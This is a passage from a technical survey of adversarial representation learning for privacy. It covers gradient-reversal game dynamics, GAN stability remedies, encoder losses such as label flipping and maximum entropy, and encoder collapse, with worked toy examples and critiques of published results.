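Suppose both players update at the same time, each using the other's old position, as they do under gradient reversal. Then $w$ becomes $1-0.1=0.9$ and $v$ becomes $1+0.1=1.1$, so the squared distance from the solution is now $0.81+1.21=2.02$. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) proved that every such round multiplies the squared distance by $1+\eta^2$, where $\eta$ is the step size, so no step size makes the players spiral inwards. With a step of 0.1, one orbit takes about 63 rounds and leaves the players 37% further from the solution. With a step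 of 0.01, they drift out by only 3% per orbit, but an orbit takes about 628 rounds.

If the players alternate, the attacker moves first, to $v=1.1$, and the encoder then responds: $w = 1-0.1\times1.1 = 0.89$. The squared distance is 2.002, but this time it doesn't keep growing. The quantity $w^2+v^2+0.1\,wv$ is 2.1 at the start and after every round, so the players stay on a nearly circular ellipse where the squared distance is between 2 and 2.21. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, proved more generally that alternating players in games of this kind stay bounded and cycle.

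Extra attacker updates don't help here either. Giving the attacker $k$ updates per encoder update makes the pair rotate roughly $\sqrt{k}$ times as fast per round but doesn't bring it closer to equilibrium, according to Mescheder and colleagues' analysis.

An *extragradient* step does draw it inwards. Each player first takes a trial step, to $(0.9, 1.1)$, and works out its gradient there. Both then go back to $(1,1)$ and take the real step with the trial gradients:

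$$w = 1 - 0.1\times 1.1 = 0.89, \qquad v = 1 + 0.1\times 0.9 = 1.09.$$

The squared distance falls to 1.980. The trial step works because each player can respond to where the other is about to be. But halving the distance still takes about 139 rounds, and each round computes the gradients twice.

### Why real games can still settle

In the census experiments of Zhao and colleagues, gradient reversal and alternating updates gave nearly the same results. In the toy game, gradient reversal never works and alternating updates clearly beat it, so real privacy games must have some property that the toy game lacks. Researchers usually look for it by studying how the players move near a solution.

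Collect all the weights of both networks into one long vector. The *Jacobian* is the matrix that describes how the direction of the next update changes as that vector moves away from the solution. Each of its eigenvalues has the form $\alpha+i\beta$. A negative $\alpha$ pulls the players back towards the solution, and $\beta$ makes them rotate around it. A simultaneous step of size $\eta$ shrinks the distance only if

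$$\eta < \frac{2|\alpha|}{\alpha^2+\beta^2}, \qquad \alpha<0.$$

In the linear toy game, the Jacobian is $\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$, with eigenvalues $\pm i$. Because their real part is zero, the gradients rotate the players around the equilibrium without pulling them toward it, so training doesn't converge at any step size, however small.

Variation in the representation that is unrelated to the sensitive attribute can provide the missing pull. Suppose $z$ is $wa$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. An attacker with a large $v$ then makes confident errors on people whose $z$ is large only because of noise. These errors add a term of about $-\sigma^2v^2/8$ to its payoff, which pulls $v$ back to zero and turns the circle into an inward spiral. Mescheder and colleagues proved the corresponding result for their GAN with noise added to the data.

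In a real encoder, the information kept for the task should have much the same effect as noise, since it makes $z$ vary between people who share the sensitive attribute. Real privacy games are therefore probably more stable than the toy one. But if an encoder represents gender along a direction in which $z$ barely varies for any other reason, the players will still circle in that direction.

Even where there is some pull, fast rotation requires tiny steps. *Domain Adversarial Training* (Acuna, Law and colleagues, 2022) analyses gradient reversal and gives an example with eigenvalues of about $-3\pm99i$. By the formula above, the learning rate for that example must stay below about 0.0006. Without the rotation, the limit would be 0.67, about a thousand times higher. (The paper's slightly different formula also gives about 0.0006, though the paper prints a figure ten times larger.) A learning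 rate that works well for the task alone can therefore be far too high for the game, which may be why this kind of training is so sensitive to its settings.

### Which point counts as the solution

The toy game has one obvious solution. With neural networks it isn't even clear what the players should converge to.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a point where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. A *local* Nash equilibrium requires this only for small changes. Nash equilibria suit games in which both players move at once, but here a defender releases an encoder first and an attacker then trains against it. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) argues that GANs and similar games have this leader–follower structure. It defines a *local minimax* point, where the first player can't do better with a small change,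 given that the second player will respond.

The two definitions can disagree. In one of their examples, $x$ minimises and $y$ maximises

$$-x^2+5xy-y^2.$$

The point $(0,0)$ is not a local Nash equilibrium, because with $y$ fixed at zero, moving $x$ in either direction lowers the payoff. But if $y$ is always set to its best response, $2.5x$, the payoff becomes $5.25x^2$, so the best choice of $x$ is zero. A privacy defender wants a solution that accounts for the attacker's response in this way, because an encoder that only does well against a fixed attacker could fail against the next one.

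A Nash equilibrium may also not exist. Jin and colleagues point out that the payoff $\sin(x+y)$ doesn't have even a local one. A global leader–follower solution exists if the payoff is continuous and both players' choices lie in closed, bounded sets, but finding it is NP-hard in general.

Settling for an approximate local solution doesn't remove the difficulty. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, proved that such solutions exist for smooth payoffs when the neighborhood that counts as local is small enough, but that computing them is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD, such as finding a Nash equilibrium, always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. The hardness proof needed a constraint linking the two players' choices, which is unnatural for two separate networks. Bernasconi and Castiglioni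 (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that the problem is hard even when each player's choices are constrained separately.

They also explain how this differs from ordinary training, which isn't convex either. Gradient descent on one loss lowers that loss as training proceeds, so it can't return to where it started. Gradient descent-ascent in general has no quantity that steadily falls, which fits its tendency to cycle. These are worst-case results, and a particular privacy game may be much easier. But they rule out a fast optimiser guaranteed to work on every game, unless PPAD problems turn out to be easy.

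### Changing the optimiser

Several remedies keep the same networks but change the update rule. The table shows five such rules applied to the linear toy game, again starting from $(1,1)$ with a step size of 0.1.

| Update rule | Position after one round | Squared distance | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous (gradient reversal) | (0.90, 1.10) | 2.020 | Spirals outwards |
| Alternating | (0.89, 1.10) | 2.002 | Bounded orbit |
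| Second-order Runge–Kutta | (0.895, 1.095) | 2.00005 | Spirals outwards very slowly |
| Extragradient | (0.89, 1.09) | 1.980 | Spirals inwards |
| Simultaneous with gradient penalty | (0.90, 1.00) | 1.810 | Spirals inwards |

**Unequal learning rates.** In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) gave the discriminator and the generator separate learning rates. They proved convergence to a local Nash equilibrium, assuming that the discriminator settles at a best response to any fixed generator. In Jin and colleagues' example, the players circle $(0,0)$ when they have equal learning rates and take very small steps, but spiral in if $y$ learns even slightly faster than $x$.

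The toy privacy game violates the assumption because, for any $w$ other than zero, the attacker can always do better by making $v$ larger, so it has no best response. A faster attacker only stretches the circle into an ellipse. Mescheder and colleagues tried two learning rates on their version and found no improvement.

**Gradient penalties** discourage the discriminator from having a steep slope, meaning a score that changes quickly as its input changes. The penalty is $\gamma/2$ times the squared slope, averaged over real data (called $R_1$) or generated data ($R_2$). In the toy game, the slope of the attacker's logit is $v$, so the penalty is $\gamma v^2/2$, and it pulls $v$ towards zero just as noise would. With $\gamma=1$, the players halve their distance from the solution in about 15 rounds, compared with 139 for extragradient.

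Mescheder and colleagues proved that GAN training with either penalty converges if it starts close enough to the solution. They assumed that the generator can match the real data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any mismatch. In their experiments on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels, GANs trained without a penalty soon produced only a narrow range of images, while training with $R_1$ was stable.

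**Optimistic steps.** An extragradient step pays for two gradients and uses only the second to move. An optimistic step saves the cost by reusing the previous round's gradient to anticipate the next one. If $g_t$ is the gradient in round $t$, the encoder's update is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - 2\eta\, g_t + \eta\, g_{t-1}.$$

Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) proved in *Training GANs with Optimism* that this rule converges in games like $wv$. In their experiments, GANs trained with an optimistic version of Adam, a standard optimiser, generated better small images than those trained with Adam itself. Gidel and colleagues reported gains of 4 to 6% on two image-quality scores from extragradient-style methods and averaging. Their convergence proofs assume payoffs with a much simpler shape than a neural network's.

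A developer can also let the players cycle and keep the average of their weights, which takes even less computation. This works on a circle because the average position is the centre. In the toy game, averaging works for alternating updates but fails for simultaneous ones, which spiral outward too fast. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves that the error of the average shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. These results require the payoff to be linear in each player's weights. With neural encoders it isn't, and the average of two encoders that hide gender in different ways may not hide it at all.

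**Higher-order solvers.** Gradient descent can be seen as a crude way of following a smooth path. Each step goes straight in the current direction, so it overshoots wherever the path bends. Acuna and colleagues replaced it with Runge–Kutta methods, which follow curved paths more accurately. The second-order version takes a trial step, then moves from the original point along the average of the gradients at the two points.

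They tested it on domain adaptation with a large network, training on synthetic images and measuring accuracy on real ones. It raised the accuracy of the original gradient-reversal method from 71.7% to 73.8%. It raised the accuracy of a stronger method from 72.9% to 76.4% and cut training from 29,500 iterations to 10,500. Each iteration needs two gradients but took less than twice as long, so the total time still fell.

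The guarantee assumes that the smooth path leads into the solution. In the toy game the smooth path is a circle, and a better solver only follows the circle more closely. Extragradient did worst in the tests on handwritten digits because it couldn't train with a learning rate above 0.006, so the ranking in the table may not hold for real networks.

Adam makes rotation worse. Its momentum setting controls how much of the previous direction carries over into the next step. In ordinary training this smooths the path, but when the players are circling it keeps them moving in an outdated direction. Feng, Ou and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that Adam diverges on games like $wv$ whatever its settings. Where there is some pull towards the solution, it can converge if the steps are small enough. For strongly rotating games, their formula implies that the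 usual momentum of 0.9 makes the largest safe step about 19 times smaller than it would be without momentum. Their analysis covers only training without sampling noise, but in their GAN experiments, which had such noise, lower momentum went with smaller gradients and better image scores. Lowering the momentum requires no extra computation, so it is easy to try first.

*Controlled-Minimax* (Luo, Chen and Zhu, 2026) borrows from control engineering, adding a brake that opposes each player's current velocity. The paper proves that, with a strong enough brake, both velocities die away near a solution, but this doesn't guarantee that the players stop at the solution. In the linear toy game, with only the brake added to their equations, the players would stop with at least 89% of the distance to the solution remaining. The paper's plotted run for the Dirac-GAN does reach the solution, so the practical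 algorithm evidently does better than the theorem guarantees.

### How stable GAN training is now

GANs' reputation for instability dates mostly from the 2010s and is now partly out of date. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) set out to show that a good loss makes most of the field's tricks unnecessary. Their model, R3GAN, uses a *relativistic* loss, which trains the discriminator to score a real image higher than the generated image it is compared with. An ordinary discriminator judges each image separately. They also added both gradient penalties, used no momentum, and replaced the old network designs with modern ones. On 256 × 256 faces, R3GAN scored 2.75 on FID, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones (lower is better), compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, a leading older GAN.

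The same paper illustrates how much depends on the details with a small GAN trained on images of three stacked handwritten digits, which have 1,000 possible combinations.

| Loss | Combinations generated |
|---|---|
| Relativistic, both penalties | 1,000 |
| Ordinary, both penalties | 693 |
| Relativistic, $R_1$ only | Diverged |
| Ordinary, $R_1$ only | Diverged |

Huang and colleagues had proved that training with the relativistic loss and only the $R_1$ penalty converges near the solution, but in practice it diverged, and changing the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 100 made no difference. They attribute this to training starting far from the solution, where the theorem doesn't apply. Early on, a penalty on real images does little to control the discriminator's slope on generated ones, which exploded. Most convergence proofs in this area also hold only near the solution, so they offer little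 guidance about early training.

Later work has adopted the recipe. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) uses the relativistic loss with both penalties, but approximates the penalties because computing them exactly requires a second, compute-heavy pass of backpropagation. *AgentGarten* (2026) shows how to compute them exactly without that pass when most of the discriminator is frozen. But *When Does Adversarial Refinement Help?* (2026) reports a negative result from adapting R3GAN to fill gaps in time series.

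Many recent systems also avoid the unstable early phase by starting from a generator that already works. *Stable Audio 3* (2026) adds adversarial training after ordinary pretraining and attributes the greater stability of the early steps to this good starting point. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026) adds its adversarial loss to an image model that has already converged. Both start much closer to the region that the local theorems describe.

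In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) used a single adversarial loss to turn large text-to-image models, which normally need many steps per image, into one-step generators. On one of these models, they matched the best score of a leading rival method with about a ninth of the rival's computing time. But when they used a standard Transformer as the discriminator's trainable part, it collapsed until they limited how strongly it could amplify changes in its input. Long runs also improved at first, then oscillated and slowly got worse.

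They traced this decline to a random transformation in their discriminator, which passes images through a frozen vision network and then randomly mixes the resulting features. As is usual, they had drawn the mixing once and kept it. When they swapped in a new random mixing, the discriminator's average margin between real and generated images fell from about 5 to about 0. However, simple classifiers trained from scratch could tell the two apart more easily through a new mixing than through the old one. The generator had removed the differences visible through the mixing it trained against and left others in place. Redrawing the mixing every 5,000 steps prevented the decline. An encoder trained against a single attacker could fail in the same way.

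### What carries over to privacy

Acuna and colleagues' experiments are the closest of these to a privacy game. The game is the same, except that the encoder hides which dataset an image came from. Acuna and colleagues reported higher accuracy on the new dataset, which suggests that the encoder hid the dataset better, but they didn't measure leakage with a fresh attacker. The GAN papers mostly judged the quality of the generator's output.

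Work on hiding personal attributes has often used an ordinary gradient reversal layer. Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), for example, used one in *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations* to train an encoder to remove gender from face photographs, and Ganhör's team used one for recommendations. In the toy game, this method spirals outwards. Lower momentum, alternating updates and a second-order solver would all be simple to try instead, and none of them weakens the attacker.

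Gradient penalties need more care because they weaken the training attacker. At the solution of a GAN, the ideal discriminator is flat, so the penalty doesn't weaken it there. But a privacy defender usually accepts some leakage in exchange for utility, and then the best attacker is not flat. The penalty keeps the training attacker from performing at its best, so the attacker's loss understates the leakage.

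*DecompGAIL* (2025), which trains simulated drivers against a discriminator, found that gradient penalties modestly helped a simple version of the system but made a better version less realistic overall. Whether a car collides or leaves the road depends on sharp boundaries, which a discriminator with a limited slope can't represent well. An encoder could exploit the same weakness by recording gender in small, abrupt differences that an attacker with a limited slope can't detect but an unrestricted one can.

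## What happens when one network gets ahead of the other

The encoder learns what to hide only from the gradient that comes back through the attacker. If the attacker is too weak, that gradient carries no information about the leak. If the attacker is too confident, the gradient almost disappears. The two networks are in *balance* when the encoder receives a gradient that is large enough to learn from and that points towards less leakage. The attacker's success rate is a poor guide to balance, because the encoder may be learning nothing from an attacker that seems evenly matched because it is right half the time.

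### How much signal reaches the encoder

In the toy game, the encoder outputs $z=wa$ and the attacker's logit is $vz$. The slope of the payoff in $w$ is

$$\frac{v}{1+e^{vw}} = v\,(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the attacker gives to the right answer. Set $w=1$, so that the representation gives the attribute away completely and the encoder has everything still to learn.

| Attacker's weight $v$ | Probability $p$ of the right answer | Encoder's gradient |
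|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 |

At $v=0$ the attacker's output doesn't depend on $z$, so changing the representation has no effect on it. At $v=10$ the output depends heavily on $z$, but the attacker already gives the right answer a probability so close to 1 that a small change in $w$ barely alters its loss. The encoder therefore gets almost no gradient from either an untrained attacker or an overconfident one. The gradient peaks at 0.28 when $v$ is about 1.3, where the attacker gives the right answer a probability of 0.78.

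Raising $\lambda$ doesn't solve this. Restoring the gradient at $v=10$ to 0.27 would take a $\lambda$ of about 590, and the gradient would then jump to about 160 if the attacker returned to $v=1$. Adam doesn't solve it either. It rescales each weight's update by the recent size of the summed task and attacker gradients, so once the attacker's share is tiny, the encoder trains almost as if it had no defence.

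### An attacker that misses the leak

An attacker at $v=0$ soon improves, because its own gradient is large there. The problem is worse if the attacker can't represent the pattern at all. Suppose the encoder outputs 0 for every man, and $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability for every woman. The attacker's logit is $vz+c$, with one weight and one offset. The average of $z$ is zero in both groups, so this attacker does best by setting $v=c=0$ and predicting 50% every time. Its loss is 0.69 and the encoder's gradient is zero, as they would be under perfect privacy, even though an attacker that could square $z$ would classify everyone correctly.

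A capable attacker can also miss a leak when its training lags behind the encoder's. It learns to read the representation from some updates earlier, so if the encoder changes quickly enough, the attacker's accuracy stays near chance even though the representation still contains the leaked information in a new form.

Pittaluga and colleagues point out that weak attackers matter less in domain adaptation, because the encoder there only has to beat a fairly simple attacker during training, not a new one afterwards.

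### An attacker that is too sure

The attacker's gradient in the toy game is $w(1-p)$, which shares the factor $1-p$ with the encoder's gradient. When the attacker's prediction for a record is confident and correct, $p$ is close to 1 and both gradients are small. A small gradient is fine for the attacker, which has little more to learn from that record, but the encoder needs to change that record most.

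*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which trains language models to resist jailbreaks and forget chosen knowledge, calls this a conceptual problem with gradient reversal. Its training worked better in alternating phases, where a classifier learned first and the main network then changed its representations. The paper suggests the mismatched gradients may be why. *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019), a survey, had already noted that gradient reversal optimises the true minimax objective, which is vulnerable to vanishing gradients.

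The encoder's gradient is also unhelpful when the attacker is confidently wrong. With $w=1$ and $v=-5$, the gradient is $-4.97$, which drives $w$ up and away from zero. The encoder therefore gets a weak gradient when the attacker predicts the attribute easily, and a strong one that pushes the groups further apart when the attacker's predictions are wrong.

Swapping the labels, the usual fix in GANs, makes the gradient $vp$, which is 0.73 at $v=1$ and nearly 5 at $v=5$. The gradient therefore no longer fades when the attacker is right and confident. But the encoder still moves $w$ past 0, and the two groups trade places.

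### Training against the attacker's current answer

Pittaluga's team changed the target with a *label-flip* loss, which treats the opposite of the attacker's current prediction as the correct answer. If the attacker predicts "yes", the encoder trains towards "no", whether or not "yes" was right. In the toy game, the gradient is the same size as with swapped labels while the attacker is right, but it always points towards $w=0$, from either side, so the encoder gains nothing from making the attacker confidently wrong.

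The experiments used Places-365, a large collection of scene photographs. An encoder turned each 224 × 224 colour photograph into a 28 × 28 array with three channels. In one experiment it had to hide whether a photograph showed an army base while keeping airport terminals recognisable, and in another the two categories swapped roles. Half the photographs in each test belonged to the hidden category, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows how accurately attackers detected that category. The figures for training attackers come from validation images, and those for fresh attackers come from test images.

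| Attacker and encoder loss | Hiding army bases | Hiding airport terminals |
|---|---|---|
| Training attacker, swapped labels | 51.1% | 50.1% |
| Training attacker, label flip | 52.1% | 53.6% |
| Fresh attacker, swapped labels | 84.3% | 84.5% |
| Fresh attacker, label flip | 65.3% | 73.5% |

A developer who chose between the two losses by the training attacker's performance would have picked the worse one both times. For army bases, the fresh attackers' error rates imply a leakage of at least 0.37 bits with swapped labels and at least 0.07 bits with label flipping, out of a possible 1 bit. Swapped labels did little better than crude blurring, which left airport terminals detectable 86.9% of the time. The label-flip encoders also stayed useful. The one that hid army bases allowed 91.6% accuracy on airport terminals, compared with 96.7% on the original photographs.

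The fresh attackers' results are somewhat reliable because the team trained them until their validation accuracy stopped rising, cut the learning rate tenfold, and trained until it levelled off again. This took between 1 and 4.5 million iterations against the label-flip encoders, while classifiers trained on the original photographs passed 90% accuracy within 20,000 iterations.

The attacker first trained alone for 5,000 iterations against a randomly initialised encoder. The two then alternated, and the encoder trained for 860,000 iterations in all. Both started with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. The attacker kept that rate, while the encoder's fell by a factor of about 0.56 every 200,000 iterations, ending at a tenth of the attacker's. The team found that this decay made a significant difference to how well fresh attackers did. As the encoder's updates get smaller, an attacker that adapts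 quickly can keep up with it.

With label flipping, the encoder still leaked a lot, and it leaked more when it had to preserve more utility. Newly trained attackers detected army bases 71.7% of the time when the encoder also had to keep alleys recognisable, and 80.7% of the time when it had to keep both alleys and airfields recognisable.

Other results in the same study suggest that training stopped well short of the best encoder. The team trained some encoders with no useful task, requiring only that the outputs vary from image to image. A fresh attacker detected army bases 75.4% of the time against the encoder trained this way to hide them, but only 65.3% of the time against one that also had to help with airport terminals, even though an extra demand can't improve the best achievable privacy. An encoder trained to hide airfields under the same variance requirement hid army bases better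 than either, with a detection rate of 63.9%. The paper gives one figure per encoder, so some of this may be luck, but luck alone is unlikely to explain gaps of 10 points or more.

### Collapse

If the adversarial weight $\lambda$ is too large, the encoder can collapse, giving every input the same output, because destroying the representation produces a lower loss than leaking information from it. *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* (2026), which uses an adversary to separate different kinds of information within a representation, found that its model was stable and accurate with adversarial weights between 0.001 and 0.1. Performance fell sharply above 1, and at 10 the model effectively failed. The right range depends on how a developer scales the losses, so these numbers don't apply to other systems, but other systems probably also fail suddenly at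 high weights.

The encoder can also collapse during training and get stuck, even when better solutions exist. Pittaluga's team traced this to the encoder's inner layers, where most units were ReLUs, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Training against a strong attacker can drive a layer's weights to zero, or its biases so far negative that every ReLU outputs zero for every image. Small changes to the weights then have no effect on the output, so the gradient vanishes and the encoder can't recover.

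Batch normalisation is the obvious remedy for collapse, but the ordinary version does not rule it out in an image network. It rescales a layer's outputs to zero mean and unit variance, which prevents them from all being equal, but it computes the mean and variance over positions in the image as well as over images in the batch. Suppose the output has two positions, and the encoder always produces $+1$ on the left and $-1$ on the right. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1, but the output is the same for every photograph. A convolutional encoder can produce this pattern, even though it treats every position alike in principle, because it can detect position from the padding at the image's borders.

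The team's fix was *per-location* normalisation, which computes a separate mean and variance for each position across the batch. In the two-position example, the left-hand output never varies between photographs, so it fails the test. They also removed the learnable biases, which stops the encoder from switching its ReLUs off. They compared four versions, all with a normalisation layer at the output, on the task of hiding army bases.

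| Normalisation in the encoder's inner layers | What happened to the outputs |
|---|---|
| None | All violated the variance requirement |
| Ordinary, no biases | 75% had zero variance |
| Per-location, with biases | None had zero variance, but 90% were below 0.5 |
| Per-location, no biases | Met the requirement |

The last version trained stably in every reported experiment. It needs large batches (128 images in these experiments) because it computes each position's statistics from the batch alone. It also guarantees only that the outputs vary, not that they are useful. When the encoder was trained only to hide airfields, accuracy at recognising car showrooms fell from 95.8% to 56.5%.

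Models can collapse even without an attacker. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) studied image classifiers that learn representations of both images and labels. Late in training, the label representations converged until they were indistinguishable. A *stop-gradient*, which treats one side's output as a constant during the backward pass, prevented this without slowing early learning. In a privacy game, a stop-gradient between the attacker and the encoder would disable the defence, which depends on the gradient passing between them.

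### Rewarding uncertainty

Label flipping works only for attributes with two values, because an attribute with five has no "opposite answer". The maximum-entropy loss from Roy and Boddeti works for any number of values. The attacker trains as usual, but the encoder learns to make the attacker's predicted probabilities as even as possible.

Cross-entropy loss can miss a difference between attackers that entropy captures. For example, suppose an attribute has three possible values and the first is correct. One attacker assigns them probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.5, and another assigns 0.33 to each. The cross-entropy loss is the same for both because it depends only on the probability of the correct value, but the first set of probabilities is more informative and has lower entropy. Training the encoder with entropy also requires no sensitive labels, so a developer can train it partly on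 data from people who never disclosed the attribute.

If the attacker were ideal, the new loss would lead to the same solution, because the average entropy of the attacker's predictions would equal its cross-entropy loss. Real attackers aren't ideal, so the new loss does make a difference, and it changes the path training takes.

In the toy game the encoder's gradient becomes $v^2w\,p(1-p)$. Close to the solution this is about $v^2w/4$, which shrinks as $w$ shrinks and changes sign when $w$ does, so it pulls $w$ towards zero but not past it. When the players start from $w=v=1$ and take very small steps, $w$ falls towards zero and $v$ settles at about 1.8, so they no longer circle.

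The table compares the four losses at $w=1$.

| Encoder's loss | Gradient at $v=1$ | At $v=5$ | At $v=10$ | Direction once $w$ reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative cross-entropy | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.0005 | Past zero |
| Swapped labels | 0.73 | 4.97 | 10.0 | Past zero |
| Label flip | 0.73 | 4.97 | 10.0 | Back to zero |
| Maximum entropy | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.005 | Stays at zero |

At $v=5$, maximum entropy keeps much more of its signal than negative cross-entropy does, but by $v=10$ it has almost none left. Label flipping keeps its signal when the attacker is confident, but also near the solution, so with finite steps the encoder jitters around zero.

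Maximum entropy is also weak here because the encoder's weight $w$ approaches zero but never reaches it. If training stops at $w=0.01$, an attacker with $v=1.8$ gives each group a probability close to 50%, yet $z$ is still positive for one group and negative for the other. A new attacker with $v=500$ would be 99% confident and always right. Normalising the representation to a fixed variance, as Pittaluga's team did, keeps the encoder from hiding the attribute just by shrinking its output.

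### How well maximum entropy works

Roy and Boddeti confirmed the change in dynamics with their own linear game, in which the encoder, the attacker and the task head had one weight each. When they fixed the task head's weight at zero, the likelihood version (negative cross-entropy) cycled and the entropy version converged. Both versions converged when they gave the attacker the square of the representation instead of the representation itself, so the cycling depends on both the loss and the attacker's form.

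The clearest practical gain from maximum entropy was on the Extended Yale B face photographs, where the task was to identify which of 38 people was pictured while hiding which of five directions the light came from. Networks trained with the likelihood loss and with maximum entropy both identified people 89% of the time, but the attacker's accuracy was 57% with the likelihood loss and 40% with maximum entropy. On the Adult census data, the attacker scored 67.7% and 65.5% respectively, too close to the 67.5% baseline for the difference to mean much.

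The results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, are less impressive than they first look. Its 100 classes fall into 20 superclasses of five, such as "aquatic mammals", which includes "beaver" and "dolphin". The encoder had to reveal the superclass and hide the class. Roy and Boddeti list only the settings that no other setting beats on both measures, and the table below shows a few of them. The last column gives the score of a trivial attack that takes the superclass predicted by the task head and picks one of its five classes at random.

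| Encoder's loss | Superclass accuracy | Fresh attacker's accuracy | Trivial attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 71.3% | 15.4% | 14.3% |
| Maximum entropy | 71.2% | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| Likelihood | 69.4% | 14.4% | 13.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 63.8% | 8.4% | 12.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 62.0% | 5.0% | 12.4% |

At the highest task accuracy, maximum entropy leaked slightly more than the likelihood loss. It appears better only at lower task accuracy, where the attacker's accuracy seems to drop steeply for a modest loss of utility. But in those rows the fresh attacker did worse than the trivial attack, so it can't have been close to the best attacker, and its low accuracy doesn't show that the leakage was low. Maximum entropy may have made the class harder to learn without removing it.

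A newer retest is also discouraging. Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, trained several defences under matched conditions, with 20 runs of each. The encoder compressed celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset and sent them over a simulated noisy radio link. The task was to tell whether the person was smiling, and the sensitive attribute was gender. A fresh attacker scored 56.9% at inferring gender with no defence, 57.0% with maximum entropy and 70.6% with gradient reversal. On a smaller set of runs, a larger attacker with ten times the training raised the maximum-entropy score from 55.2% to 57.1%.

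About 58% of the photographs in CelebA show women, and only the attacker on gradient reversal did better than always answering "female". The test therefore can't rank the other methods, but it does show that gradient reversal made leakage worse. The significance test that Eid's team reports implies a standard deviation of about 17 points between the gradient-reversal runs, so some runs probably leaked heavily and others hardly at all. An encoder rewarded for the adversary's confident mistakes, and therefore for keeping the groups apart, could produce that pattern.

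*Fairness by Learning Orthogonal Disentangled Representations* (2020) used maximum entropy as one component of a method that splits the representation into a task part and a sensitive part. On four of its five datasets, the entropy loss alone brought no noticeable gain over only training the two parts to predict their own labels. The entropy loss helped when combined with a constraint that pushed the two parts to carry different information.

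### Focusing on the easily confused classes

Maximum entropy requires the attacker to assign equal probability to every value of the attribute, which can conflict with the task. On CIFAR-100, an encoder that reveals "aquatic mammal" rules out 95 of the 100 classes, so the attacker's probabilities can't be equal across all of them.

*Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) proposes *focal entropy*, which concentrates on the classes most similar to the true one. For each input, the method divides the classes into the $k$ most similar and the rest, and rewards the encoder for making the attacker undecided within each group. With 100 classes and $k=5$, the formula sets a target probability of 19% for each similar class and 5% for the other 95 combined. (The paper's text instead describes an equal split between the groups.) A CIFAR-100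 superclass also contains five classes, so the encoder could meet this target and still reveal the superclass.

That probably explains their best result. In their own CIFAR-100 comparison, replacing ordinary entropy with focal entropy raised task accuracy from 70% to 82% while the attacker's accuracy stayed at 16%. At 82% task accuracy, the trivial attack would score 16.4%, so the attacker learned about as much as the task itself reveals.

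According to Klein and Nabi, existing methods often suffer because the task predictor and the attacker learn at different speeds. They cite earlier GAN research by Salimans and colleagues for this and don't measure the speeds themselves. In their CIFAR-100 training curves, accuracy oscillates repeatedly under ordinary entropy but changes fairly smoothly under focal entropy. They attribute the oscillation to shortcuts such as label swapping, where the encoder disguises each class as another and a new attacker only has to learn which classes were swapped. Focal entropy instead tends to map many classes onto a few, which does destroy information.

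One experiment on CelebA hid the identities of about 10,000 people while keeping 40 facial attributes readable. Without an adversary, an attacker identified people 75.1% of the time. Ordinary entropy cut this to 6.1% and focal entropy to below 1%, both with 90% task accuracy. Against focal entropy, an attacker with about twice the capacity improved only from 0.7% to 0.9%. Focal entropy needs a good choice of $k$, however. A very small $k$ amounts to ordinary entropy, and a very large one maps everyone onto a single identity, which is a form of collapse. Between those extremes, the attacker's accuracy rose and fell with $k$ and was lowest at about 16.

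The comparisons with other methods are much weaker evidence, because Klein and Nabi copied those methods' figures from earlier papers and some don't match. The table shows three cases, with task accuracy first and attacker accuracy second.

| Dataset and rival method | As Klein and Nabi list it | As Roy and Boddeti reported it |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, likelihood | 74%, 80% | 71.3%, 15.4% |
| German credit records, maximum entropy | 72%, 80% | 86.3%, 72.7% |
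| Extended Yale B, maximum entropy | 89%, 57% | 89%, 40% |

The first pair is identical to the one Klein and Nabi list for the same method on the German credit data, so it looks like a copying error. The German figures for maximum entropy match those in *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning* (2019), where the sensitive attribute was age, but Klein and Nabi describe theirs as gender. If Roy and Boddeti's own figures are used instead, focal entropy's 80% task accuracy and 70% attacker accuracy on that dataset are no longer better on both measures.

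On the German, Adult and Yale data, Klein and Nabi also set $k$ to the total number of classes. Every class then counts as similar and the loss reduces to ordinary entropy, so any gain there must come from something else, such as their divided representation or their settings. Their fairness results were mixed as well. When they predicted smiling on CelebA with gender as the sensitive attribute, their method had the highest accuracy of the seven tested, at 98%, but tied for the largest gap between how often it predicted a smile for men and for women.

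## What inner steps, warm-up and pretraining cost

Keeping the training attacker good enough to guide the encoder takes computing time. A developer can train the attacker before the contest begins, give it several updates in each round, or do both. The developer then usually has to repeat the run many times to find settings that work. The total cost is

$$C = M\,\big[\,P + N\,(c_E + k\,c_A)\,\big].$$

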